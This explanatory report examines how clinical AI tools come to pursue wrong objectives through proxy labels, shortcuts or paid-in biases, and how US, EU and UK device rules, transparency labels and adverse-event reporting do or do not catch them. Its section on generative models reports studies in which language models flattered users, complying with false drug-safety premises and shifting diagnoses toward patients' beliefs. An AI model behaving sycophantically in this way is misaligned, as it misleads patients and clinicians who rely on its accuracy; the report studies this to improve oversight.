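# Catching a clinical AI that pursues the wrong objective after deployment

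## What does it mean for a clinical AI to pursue the wrong objective?

Clinical AI is software that predicts, recommends or acts in patient care. It includes programs that mark suspicious areas on a scan, scores that rank hospital patients by their risk of getting worse, alerts that prompt a doctor to consider a treatment, and chatbots that answer medical questions. Some of these tools are just a few if-then rules. Few engineers would now call them artificial intelligence, but they still influence care, and one of the best-documented failures involves such a rule.

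Regulators, manufacturers and hospitals run systems for noticing when a clinical tool goes wrong after it has entered use. How easily they notice depends on the type of failure. If the program that runs a CT scanner freezes halfway through an examination, the technician sees it happen, the patient has to come back, and somebody phones the manufacturer. But a hospital's model for predicting deaths from pneumonia might become less accurate after the hospital buys it because the patients are older than those in its training data. Nobody will notice this on the day, but anyone who compares the model's predictions with patients' outcomes will find the decline.

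A real pneumonia model from the 1990s had a different problem. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) recounts how Rich Caruana worked on software to help physicians decide which pneumonia patients to admit and which to treat as outpatients. His neural network predicted deaths well, with an AUROC of 0.86. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But a separate rule-learning program, using the same records, produced an odd rule that having asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The physicians on the project explained that they knew asthmatics were in danger, often sent them straight to intensive care, and so saved more of them. A hospital that used such predictions to ration beds would have given asthmatics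 the lowest priority. Yet the model would have done well on the check that exposes the ageing model, which compares predictions with recorded deaths.

The frozen scanner is a malfunction, which Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended. The ageing model shows drift, which is a fall in performance because patients, data or clinical practice have changed since training. (The glossary of the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, has a narrower term, "data drift", for a change in the incoming data, which may or may not hurt performance.) Caruana's model had a wrong objective. Here, a tool's objective is whatever its outputs reliably serve, and it is wrong when it differs from what patients need. Saying that a tool "pursues" an objective does not imply that it has desires or awareness.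 Unlike drift, a wrong objective can be present from the first day and never change.

### How training ties a model to a label

Most predictive models in medicine learn from past records. Developers choose one recorded outcome, called the label, for the model to predict from the rest of each record, such as age, blood results and previous diagnoses. The training program measures how far each prediction is from the label and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds, the predictions come, in the FDA's words, "as close as possible to the target values in the training data". The developers then test the model on records they held back, usually by comparing its predictions with the same label.

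Clinicians often want to know something other than what the model is trained to predict. In *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) use "target" only for what a system claims to predict, such as need, severity or benefit. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the target. For example, cost can stand in for need, and a documented diagnosis for disease. When developers use a proxy as the label, training fits the model to the proxy, and the target is not part of the calculation.

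*Bias in medical AI* (2024) lists death in hospital, unplanned readmission within 30 days, length of stay and diagnosis among the common labels. Each is shaped by the system that recorded it. A long stay may mean a very sick patient or a shortage of nursing-home places. A diagnosis reflects one clinician's judgement, and it will be missing if nobody ordered the test. Even death, which looks like the safest label, can differ from what clinicians want to predict. In the pneumonia project, there was no reason to think that anyone had miscounted the deaths. But, as Tal argues, the physicians wanted to know who would die if every patient received the same care, and the records could show only who died under the care they actually got.

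Medicine could hardly do without proxies, and a proxy that tracks its target closely for every kind of patient does no harm. Problems start when a proxy diverges from its target, particularly if it diverges more for some patients than for others.

### Five routes to a wrong objective

A badly chosen label is the most familiar way to give a clinical AI the wrong objective, a problem Bengio and colleagues call goal misspecification. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) give the standard example in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They found that a risk score understated how sick Black patients were because it predicted the cost of care instead of illness. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (2026) reports that researchers still often measure health by spending or by the number of visits. It also describes a proxy shaped by clinical convention rather than a shortage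 of data. British clinicians long adjusted estimates of kidney function for ethnicity, and critics have questioned this because it may affect who qualifies for specialist care or a transplant.

Shortcuts are harder to foresee because the label may be correct. The model relies on a feature that correlates with the label in the training data instead of on the disease. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (2026) describes models meant to find lung disease on chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic that picked up on the font of a hospital's text annotations, on chest drains, and on whether staff had taken the image with a portable machine. Staff use portable machines for patients who are too ill to stand, so that shortcut works fairly well until the model is used at another hospital.

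A hospital can also keep using a model whose shortcut is useless there. The Epic Sepsis Model, built into a widely used electronic record system, estimates every 20 minutes how likely each inpatient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* describes a test on 77,000 adults at the university's own hospitals. When predictions from the whole stay were counted, the model ranked patients with sepsis above patients without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, for predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model relies on tests and treatments that clinicians order when they already suspect sepsis. If so, it would predict fairly well which patients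 doctors are already worried about, which is of little use as an early warning.

Sometimes a tool has the wrong objective because someone paid to have it built in. Practice Fusion, a vendor of electronic health records, sought nearly $1 million from an opioid company to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, according to the Department of Justice.

An institution can also openly choose an objective for its own reasons. The programmes that used the cost-based score exist partly to reduce spending, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice for that purpose. The score is therefore a poor label from the patient's perspective, even though it fairly represents the payer's goal. Whether such an objective counts as wrong depends on what the institution owes its patients, which a technical test cannot determine.

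Generative models can acquire an objective that nobody wrote down. After training a language model on a large body of text, developers usually tune it further, often on human ratings that reward the answers people prefer. People seem to prefer agreement, and one result is sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested this with drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name. They gave five models requests like "explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol", although the two are the same drug. Earlier work had shown that the models could match such names almost perfectly. Three GPT models still complied in all 50 cases, and the most resistant model, Llama3-70B, refused in 21.

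Those models are now old, and prompting can reduce the problem. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 94% of the requests with the correct reason. The problem persists, though. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) held the clinical evidence in each case fixed and varied only what the patient believed, so any shift towards the patient's view had to be sycophancy. Larger models and models with extra medical training changed their leading diagnosis less often, but they still changed it.

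### Why intent makes little difference to detection

Someone monitoring a clinical tool from the outside can see the patient data it received, the recommendation it made and, later, what happened to the patient. Suppose two alerts for chronic pain suggest the same long-acting drug for the same patients. Marketers wrote the rule behind the first alert to favour that drug. The second is a model that learned from the prescribing records of clinics where the drug's sales representatives had been busy for years, though none of its developers wanted to sell anything. The two alerts have identical logs, so any check that relies on the logs must reach the same verdict on both.

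We can therefore learn about accidents from a case of fraud. If doctors, hospitals and regulators miss a pattern of recommendations that a company planned, we have little reason to expect them to notice the same pattern when it arises by accident.

The comparison applies only to the tool's behaviour, because a deliberate scheme also leaves other evidence. In the Practice Fusion case, prosecutors could set out who had asked for the money, that the opioid company's marketing department had financed the payment and helped design the alert, and that both companies expected the alert to influence prescribing. Anyone who knows about such a scheme may also talk. With a learned goal, there are no emails to subpoena and no insider to come forward. Even the developers may not know about the goal. Bengio and colleagues report that developers of general-purpose models often find it hard to predict how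 and why those models come to behave as they do.

It also matters whether people can read what a system has learned. An auditor can read an if-then rule and ask why it is there, but the equivalent tendency in a neural network is spread across a very large number of internal values. The asthma problem came to light because a program that produced readable rules had been trained on the same records as the network.

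Some differences make the accidental case easier to catch. Nobody is trying to hide a learned goal, at least at first, and a developer who hears about it has less to fear from admitting it than a company that took a bribe. Testers can also run a model on thousands of invented patients and see what it recommends, which they can't do with a marketing department. Still, there are probably fewer ways to discover a learned goal by chance, so catching it depends more on checking the recommendations themselves.

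### What counts as subtle

Some wrong objectives are easy to catch. If a chatbot explains why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, a pharmacist will notice the error because they are the same drug. The word "subtle" is best kept for a wrong objective where each recommendation is defensible, the harm is common in such patients anyway, and the tool's own metrics look good.

The first condition describes a systematic tilt, a consistent lean towards some recommendations, each of which would look defensible on its own. Suppose two drugs are both acceptable for 10,000 patients, and doctors left to themselves would prescribe each to half of them. If a tool suggests drug A for 60% of the patients, a reviewer could go through the charts one at a time without finding anything to object to. Yet 1,000 patients would have received a different drug because of the tool.

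Conversation can go wrong in the same way. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (2026) considers a patient who asks a chatbot whether touching a door handle could have given them HIV. The chatbot may mention some remote possibilities and offer reassurance. A single reply like this seems kind and fairly sensible, but therapy for obsessive–compulsive disorder depends on patients learning that the feared outcome does not happen, and repeated reassurance may keep the fear going.

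The harm is just as hard to pick out. If drug A causes a complication in 7% of patients and drug B in 5%, the even split produces 600 complications and the tilted one 620. The 20 additional patients look like the other 600, and a doctor who treats one of them has no reason to suspect the software because the complication is common with both drugs.

Good metrics can make a wrong objective harder to notice. A score is well calibrated if about 20 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% go on to have the outcome. The outcome here is the label, so a model can be well calibrated even when the label is a poor guide to need. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) call bias from a mismeasured proxy harder to detect than other kinds.

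Language models can have this problem too. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to give friendlier answers and compared each with its original. Errors on medical exam questions rose by 8.6 percentage points. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, neutral style, accuracy mostly held up or improved, so the warmth itself seems to have caused the errors. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the rise in medical errors.

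These conditions come in degrees, and a tool may meet two of them and fail the third. The documented cases are a biased sample, because someone noticed every one of them. Wrong objectives that fully meet all three conditions are the least likely to be documented, so the known cases probably make detection look easier than it is.

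## Which clinical AI tools must be watched after they go into use?

The legal duty to monitor a clinical tool after deployment depends mainly on whether the tool is a medical device. A device's manufacturer must log complaints, investigate failures and report serious ones to a regulator. Those duties don't apply to other software, which is covered only by various rules about health records, insurance and discrimination. This distinction matters for catching wrong objectives because neither the cost-based risk score nor Practice Fusion's opioid alert went through device review.

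### When US law treats software as a device

US law defines a medical device by its intended purpose, not its technology. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes the statute, which covers software if its maker intends it "for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or for treating or preventing disease. A ten-line dosing formula can therefore be a device, while a large language model sold as a general assistant usually is not, even if thousands of people ask it about their symptoms, because its developer makes no medical claim for it.

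In December 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. One is clinical decision support, which gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations. A product must meet all four criteria to qualify for this exclusion. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January, gives the agency's current reading. It replaced a stricter 2022 version, which critics accused of adding conditions that Congress never wrote, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

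Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) compared the two versions in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (CDRH is the FDA's device centre). They note that the agency did not invite public comment on the new version, which is unusual for changes of this size.

One criterion for the exclusion is that the software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor. A program that reads chest X-rays therefore does not qualify. Under the FDA's 2026 guidance, which is roughly in line with its earlier position, occasional measurements, such as the blood pressure a nurse takes at each visit, do not generally amount to a pattern, but a continuous stream of measurements does.

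The software must also display, analyse or print medical information. In 2022 the FDA counted patient information only if it was the type that clinicians normally exchange in conversation, but it was unclear what that covered. Information that clinicians don't commonly discuss can now qualify if accepted sources support its relevance to care.

The biggest change concerns what the software does with the information. To avoid being classed as a device, software must support a health professional or offer them recommendations, so tools for patients and their carers generally remain devices. Software that issues a specific directive still doesn't qualify. In 2022 the FDA treated a single recommendation, or a risk score for a particular disease, as a directive, but it has now deleted both statements. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other criteria, the agency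 intends to exercise "enforcement discretion", which means the product is still legally a device but the FDA chooses not to regulate it and can change its mind later. The agency also lists several risk scores as examples of products it intends to treat this way.

In the FDA's examples, a tool can predict a patient's future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test called BNP without authorisation. If the same tool predicts an event in the next 24 hours, or uses genetic data with no established relevance, its maker needs authorisation. Gonzalez and Newberger could not tell where the cutoff falls between "future" and "24 hours".

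Finally, clinicians must be able to review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Under the 2022 guidance, companies struggled to disclose enough without giving away trade secrets, but a summary of the general approach may now be sufficient. Because people tend to defer to a machine, the FDA also considers how automated the software is and how quickly the clinician must decide, and time-critical software still fails this criterion.

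On that reading, a tool that warns of sepsis appears to count as a device. Yet Epic sold its sepsis model to hospitals for years without FDA authorisation, so companies do not always treat such tools as devices.

The criterion on independent review probably protects patients from a wrong objective less than it appears to. A doctor who can see why the software suggests drug A can reject a bad suggestion. But if the software systematically favors drug A, its stated reasons may be sound every time, and the doctor can't see on the screen how often it has suggested drug A to other doctors.

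The FDA can bring an excluded decision support function back under regulation if it finds that using the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences and then issues a formal order. Someone must therefore discover the problem before the FDA can use this power.

The day after it issued the new guidance, the FDA withdrew a 2017 document on the clinical evaluation of software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). In that document, the agency had recommended that makers show a valid clinical association between a program's output and the condition it concerns, which is close to asking whether a label tracks its target. The document was never binding and FDA reviewers can still raise the question, but companies have lost one of the few official texts that directly addressed it.

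### How devices reach the market

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Most Class I devices go on sale without FDA review. Most Class II devices go through a process called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that the product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, known as the predicate. This often requires no new clinical trial.

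If a low- or moderate-risk device has no suitable predicate, its maker can request De Novo classification. The FDA reviews the evidence directly and sets conditions for that type of device, and later products can use the newly classified device as their predicate. Sepsis ImmunoScore, an AI tool from Prenosis, took this route in 2024. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, which requires evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective.

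The great majority of AI devices have reached the market through 510(k), which requires a device to be substantially equivalent to an older one, called the predicate. Equivalence is a weak test of whether a device pursues the right objective. If developers trained the predicate on a poor label, a newer device could match it closely by having the same fault.

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor. The agency warns that the list is incomplete because it identifies devices by AI-related terms in their public summaries. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA authorised a record 331 AI devices in 2025 and that most AI devices are in radiology.

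Sources disagree on whether any FDA-authorized AI devices are generative. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts none as of September 2026. But *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, cites UpDoc, a product with a clinician-supervised language-model function that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, which may explain the disagreement.

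### What manufacturers must do after a sale

Device manufacturers generally need a quality system, meaning written procedures for designing and testing the product, handling complaints and correcting the causes of faults. They must also report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions to the FDA.

Most of these duties begin when something happens. A complaint leads to an investigation, and a design change leads to new testing. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, sees a gap here for generative AI, because its performance may drift even without a discrete change. No general rule requires the maker of a 510(k) device to keep measuring its accuracy on real patients. But the FDA can require this for a particular type of device, and it can require further studies after premarket approval.

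Manufacturers that expect to update a model can submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists the intended changes, explains how the company will test each one and assesses the risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. The first plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress formally authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

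Suppose a plan lets a company retrain its model every quarter as long as the AUROC on a fixed test set stays above 0.85. If the test set uses the same poor label as the training data, every new version can pass and still have the wrong objective. The plan could include a test against a better measure of what patients need, but someone would have to think of it in advance.

The FDA's strongest tool for investigating a device already on sale is a surveillance order under section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The agency can issue one for Class II and III devices whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, and for some others, including certain implants and devices with significant use in children. The manufacturer has 30 days to submit a surveillance plan and must normally start surveillance within 15 months of the order. Surveillance can generally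 last up to three years, or longer if the manufacturer agrees or the device is for children.

The best-known orders concerned hardware such as metal-on-metal hip implants and surgical mesh. In principle, the FDA could order the maker of a triage model to find out whether the patients the model ranks lowest really need the least care. But the tool must be a device, and because each order addresses a specific question, somebody at the agency must already suspect a problem.

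### What the FDA has floated for generative devices

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to the paper, as quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), regulators have usually relied on testing software with a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but a generative device may have too many possible ones for that to be practical.

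The FDA proposes to judge the risk of each function by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The levels of independence range from giving information without pushing the user towards a choice, to directing the user to an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone.

In FDA examples given by Innolitics, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high risk, though both are only information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection is lower risk than autonomously ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. A developer cannot make advice less directive by adding "talk to your doctor". The FDA would also consider how a conversation is likely to develop, since a chat that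 starts with general information can end with the software telling the patient what to do.

This is a sensible way to rank individual errors, but it could underrate a slight bias repeated across millions of low-stakes suggestions. Such a bias would sit near the bottom of the grid, where the FDA would expect the least evidence, but it might harm more people than a rare mistake near the top.

After authorisation, a company might have to repeat the tests its device passed beforehand, which the FDA calls periodic re-benchmarking. This should help when the developer of an underlying language model changes it, possibly without the company's knowledge. It would not reveal a wrong objective that the device already had during the original tests if those tests did not measure it.

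The FDA also suggests sample-based clinician review, in which independent clinicians examine some of the device's real inputs and outputs. They could catch dangerous advice that no benchmark covers. But if they judge one conversation at a time, they will have as much trouble spotting a tilt in the device's recommendations as a doctor looking at one chart. They would have a better chance if they were asked to compare recommendations across the whole sample.

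The FDA is considering whether "to accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks and rely more on monitoring after sale. This is the most consequential idea in the paper. Innolitics, which had lobbied for it, argues that a premarket study covers one version of the model and one group of patients, whereas monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted.

That argument is persuasive for drift but less so for a wrong objective, because monitoring that repeats the premarket tests will have the same gaps. The trade would make sense only if companies also had to measure something new, such as patients' outcomes or the overall pattern of recommendations.

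Lenz points out that the FDA had already said in earlier guidance that postmarket data might allow it to authorise a device despite remaining questions about effectiveness. In her experience, the agency has been reluctant to do so. A pilot called TEMPO goes further by letting companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation, MedTech Dive reports. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

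The FDA describes its discussion paper as neither draft nor final guidance, and the paper leaves open whether the agency already has the legal powers it would need. Lenz thinks the ideas for monitoring after sale may require new powers. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA has not decided how to divide the monitoring among manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians and others.

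Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and formal rules could take years. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and finished the key guidance only years later. The agency has not said which generative tools are devices, or how the new grid relates to the three existing classes.

### The EU and the UK

European device law is more explicit about continuous monitoring. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires every manufacturer to have a system for actively collecting and analysing data on a device's performance throughout its life, and to report serious incidents to national authorities. Manufacturers of devices above the lowest risk class must also write periodic safety reports. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a broad simplification of the regulation.

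EU manufacturers must also report a statistically significant increase in certain less serious incidents and expected side effects. This duty, called trend reporting, is better suited than most to detecting subtle harm because no single event has to look alarming. But someone must first connect the events with the software. The manufacturer also compares how often they occur with the rate it expected. If that rate came from patients already treated with the tool's help, it already includes the extra harm.

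The EU's AI Act will also require providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. Many medical devices that contain AI will count as high-risk. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has delayed these duties, and it was in force by late July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in medical devices, the start date has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. For stand-alone systems on the Act's own list of high-risk uses, it has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

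Under the Act, makers of medical devices will have to report incidents only when these involve a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, because the device regulation already covers harm to health. The Commission can also limit requirements that duplicate device law.

The list of stand-alone systems may matter more here because it includes some tools that US device law leaves out. They include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, systems that assess risk and set prices for health insurance, and systems that triage emergency patients. A score that selects patients for extra help would come under these rules only if it fell within one of the listed uses.

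In Great Britain, stronger rules for monitoring medical devices after they go into use took effect on 16 June 2025. Manufacturers must run a surveillance system, report serious incidents and look for trends, much as in the EU. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device regulation. The UK has no general equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so a tool outside device law is not subject to a second set of monitoring duties.

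Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US all moved more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use during 2026. Harvey thinks this could benefit patients and developers, but only if someone enforces and funds the monitoring.

### What device law leaves out

The 2016 US law also excludes software that provides administrative support to a healthcare facility. Its examples include population health management, decisions about eligibility for benefits, and the analysis of past insurance claims to predict future use of care. The last example closely matches the score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which used claims to predict costs and helped to select patients for a care programme. The FDA can bring decision support software back under regulation, but it does not have that power over administrative software.

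Device law generally does not cover insurers' tools for approving or refusing payment, because these tools determine what a plan will pay for, which is legally different from diagnosing or treating someone. For a patient who cannot afford the treatment, however, a refusal to pay may have the same effect as a refusal to treat.

Separate bodies control the formulas that rank patients for donor organs. In the US, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network sets them under federal oversight. In the UK, NHS Blood and Transplant is responsible for them.

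Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people, supervises some insurance tools itself. Its WISeR pilot uses AI in prior authorisation, the approval that some treatments need before an insurer will pay. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In the first three months, the agency that runs Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, which raised the approval rate to 84%.

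Part of the vendors' pay comes from the savings on denials. The figures show how a second opinion can expose a pattern, though not that this arrangement caused the software to approve too few requests. They exist because clinicians reviewed the requests the software had not approved and somebody kept the results. The public learned of them only through the lawsuit.

Civil-rights law covers a much wider range of tools. Under a federal rule, healthcare providers and insurers that receive federal money must not discriminate through the tools they use to support decisions about care. They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs include race, sex, age, disability or certain other characteristics, and to reduce the risk that these tools discriminate. The cost-based score did not use race as an input, so a search of its inputs would have missed the bias, though the general ban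 on discrimination could still apply.

### Health IT certification and its disappearing label

Much of the remaining software runs inside electronic health records. The US government certifies record systems through the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need a certified system to take part in some Medicare programmes. Certified systems supported care at more than 96% of hospitals when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2023) announced the first transparency requirements for algorithms in these systems.

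Those requirements took effect in January 2025. According to Nonalgorithmic, a certified system that offers a predictive tool must give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, including who developed and funded it, its purpose, its training data, how well it performs, and how the developer will monitor it. Developers must also manage the tool's risks. The requirements apply whether or not the tool is a medical device, so they cover software that the FDA does not regulate.

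A vendor paid to promote a drug would be unlikely to disclose it on a label like this, although hiding it would require a lie or an omission. The developers of a model with an accidental bias could fill in every field honestly without knowing about the bias. The label is more useful for catching a badly chosen outcome. If the label lists need as what the tool measures and cost as what its developers validated it against, an attentive buyer can ask about the mismatch.

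ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule known as HTI-5, ends both requirements on 28 December 2026. ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the labels, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the rule against discrimination. HTI-5 removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven. The government estimates that the whole rule will save $1.55 billion.

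Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the label. Some commenters pointed out that its main readers were the staff who choose, buy and oversee a hospital's software, rather than clinicians at the bedside. ONC's argument about the FDA is also weak for the tools at issue, since many are outside device law or benefit from enforcement discretion.

From 28 December, a hospital that wants this information about a predictive tool will have to ask for it in its contract with the vendor. If the tool is not a device, no federal rule will require the developer to keep checking how it performs.

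## What do adverse-event reports and recalls catch?

If a clinical tool is legally a medical device, the FDA learns of harm after sale mainly through adverse-event reports. Companies, hospitals and members of the public use these reports to tell the agency that a device may have contributed to a death, an injury or a dangerous malfunction. The FDA has long published them in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). When the reports or the manufacturer's own checks point to a fault, the manufacturer may recall the device. A software recall often means installing a corrected version.

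### From the bedside to the database

Suppose a hospital's insulin-dosing program recommends far too much for one patient, whose blood sugar falls so low that she has a seizure and needs intensive care. Her nurse suspects the program and tells the hospital's safety office. Under FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, the hospital has 10 working days to report the serious injury to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it can't identify the manufacturer. If the patient had died, the hospital would have had to report to both the manufacturer and the FDA. Nursing homes and outpatient clinics have the same duties, but doctors' offices do not.

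The manufacturer must report the injury to the FDA within 30 calendar days of learning about it. It has five working days if it needs to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public, or if the FDA has asked for faster reports of that type of event. Importers also have 30 days.

Under US regulations, a death or serious injury is reportable if a device may have caused or contributed to it, even without proof that it did. The regulations count inadequate design as a possible contribution, so on paper they cover such harm from a wrong objective even when the program ran exactly as its developers built it.

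But an injury counts as serious only if it threatens the patient's life, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. If a score ranks a patient too low and she waits four more months to see a specialist, that delay alone would not usually count.

Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. But the regulations define a malfunction as a failure to meet the device's specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and a tool with a wrong objective may meet every specification. Hospitals can report malfunctions but don't have to.

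The reporting rule for importers, eCFR's *If I am an importer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, covers information from any source, including scientific literature, and manufacturers have a similar duty. A journal article could therefore trigger a report. But an article showing that a tool favours one drug across 10,000 patients may not identify anyone the tool injured.

Manufacturers must keep a file of complaints too, and the definition of a complaint is broad. A doctor who phones the company to say that its software seems to recommend one drug too often has made a complaint, even if no patient has come to harm. The company must then decide whether the complaint describes a reportable event. If it decides that it doesn't, the complaint stays in the company's files, where other hospitals can't see it.

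Doctors, patients and carers can report directly to the FDA through MedWatch, a voluntary programme, but few do. More than 95% of the reports in MAUDE come from manufacturers, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Many hospitals also share incidents with private safety organisations such as ECRI, which keep separate records.

On the mandatory form, the reporter describes what happened, when, and how it affected the patient, and identifies the device by brand, model and serial number. Standard codes record the type of device problem and harm. The manufacturer adds the results of its investigation. A reporter could use the free-text account to describe a pattern of recommendations, but most of the other fields are designed for a single event.

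In openFDA, the agency's public data service, the most common device-problem code in reports from April to August 2026 was for failure to fuse with bone, which mainly affects dental implants. Reporters used that code about 173,000 times. They used "Computer Software Problem" about 12,000 times, and a code meaning that they had identified no problem with the device or its use about 73,000 times.

### A new database with the same reports

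In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which is meant to hold reports on all the products it regulates. The FDA scheduled MAUDE for replacement in May, but it is unclear whether the switch is complete. In June, Chen's *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (2026) described AEMS as MAUDE's replacement, but in mid-July The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still described MAUDE as a database updated monthly.

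The new system should make reports easier to find. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), users should be able to sort and chart device reports going back to 1986, whereas MAUDE covered only the last decade. The FDA also plans to publish reports in near real time. However, reporting duties haven't changed, apart from some adjustments to the codes, so the new system can't show harms that nobody reported.

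Many reports also arrive late. HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* summarises a study of about 4.4 million reports that manufacturers submitted between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% of the reports within 30 days and 13.6% late, and the other 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. About two-thirds of the late reports took more than six months. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those for high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% for low-risk devices, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*. The delay is measured from when the manufacturer hears about an event, so these figures leave out the time it took for anyone to notice the harm.

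Some adverse-event reports contain very little information. For decades the FDA let certain manufacturers submit quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports, a practice it said it had ended in 2019. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes research in *The BMJ* showing that the agency continued to accept summary reports through exemptions it never made public. In 57% of these reports, the manufacturer described an adverse event without identifying any problem with the device or its use, and 38% carried a code for insufficient information about the device problem. In addition, 11% wrongly listed a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events uncounted. The research covered medical devices in general, but AI devices fall under the same reporting system.

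### What the reports on AI devices describe

In 2023 researchers in Australia published the first systematic study of reports on machine-learning devices. They searched MAUDE for events between January 2015 and October 2021 involving 508 devices from earlier catalogues, and excluded devices they could not confirm used machine learning. This left 266 events involving 25 devices. A single mammography device accounted for 184 of the events.

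Most of these events had little to do with machine learning. In 82%, the device had trouble acquiring data, usually because of a physical fault. Scanner arms moved on their own, parts overheated and scans stopped halfway through. The researchers attributed only 25 events, about 9%, to an algorithm that processed its input incorrectly. Manufacturers filed 241 of the reports, and hospitals or other care facilities filed only 11.

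Patients were harmed in 43 events. Mistakes in using the device accounted for only 7% of all events but were four times as likely as device faults to involve harm. In five cases, someone having a heart attack used a consumer heart monitor and got a normal result. The monitor could detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, and the manufacturer classed the events as user error. In another report, a manufacturer wrote that the system and software "functioned as designed". A manufacturer could truthfully say the same about a tool with a wrong objective, because the fault would be in the design.

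One report in the study comes close to describing such a tool. An anonymous reporter thought that an insulin-dosing program lowered high blood sugar too aggressively, and that levels changed twice as fast as at other hospitals. The reporter linked this to changes in patients' heart tracings, patients needing breathing tubes, and a death. The complaint was about how the program treated patients in general, and it relied on a comparison that few clinicians could make. But the reporter gave no details of individual cases, and the manufacturer could not confirm the events.

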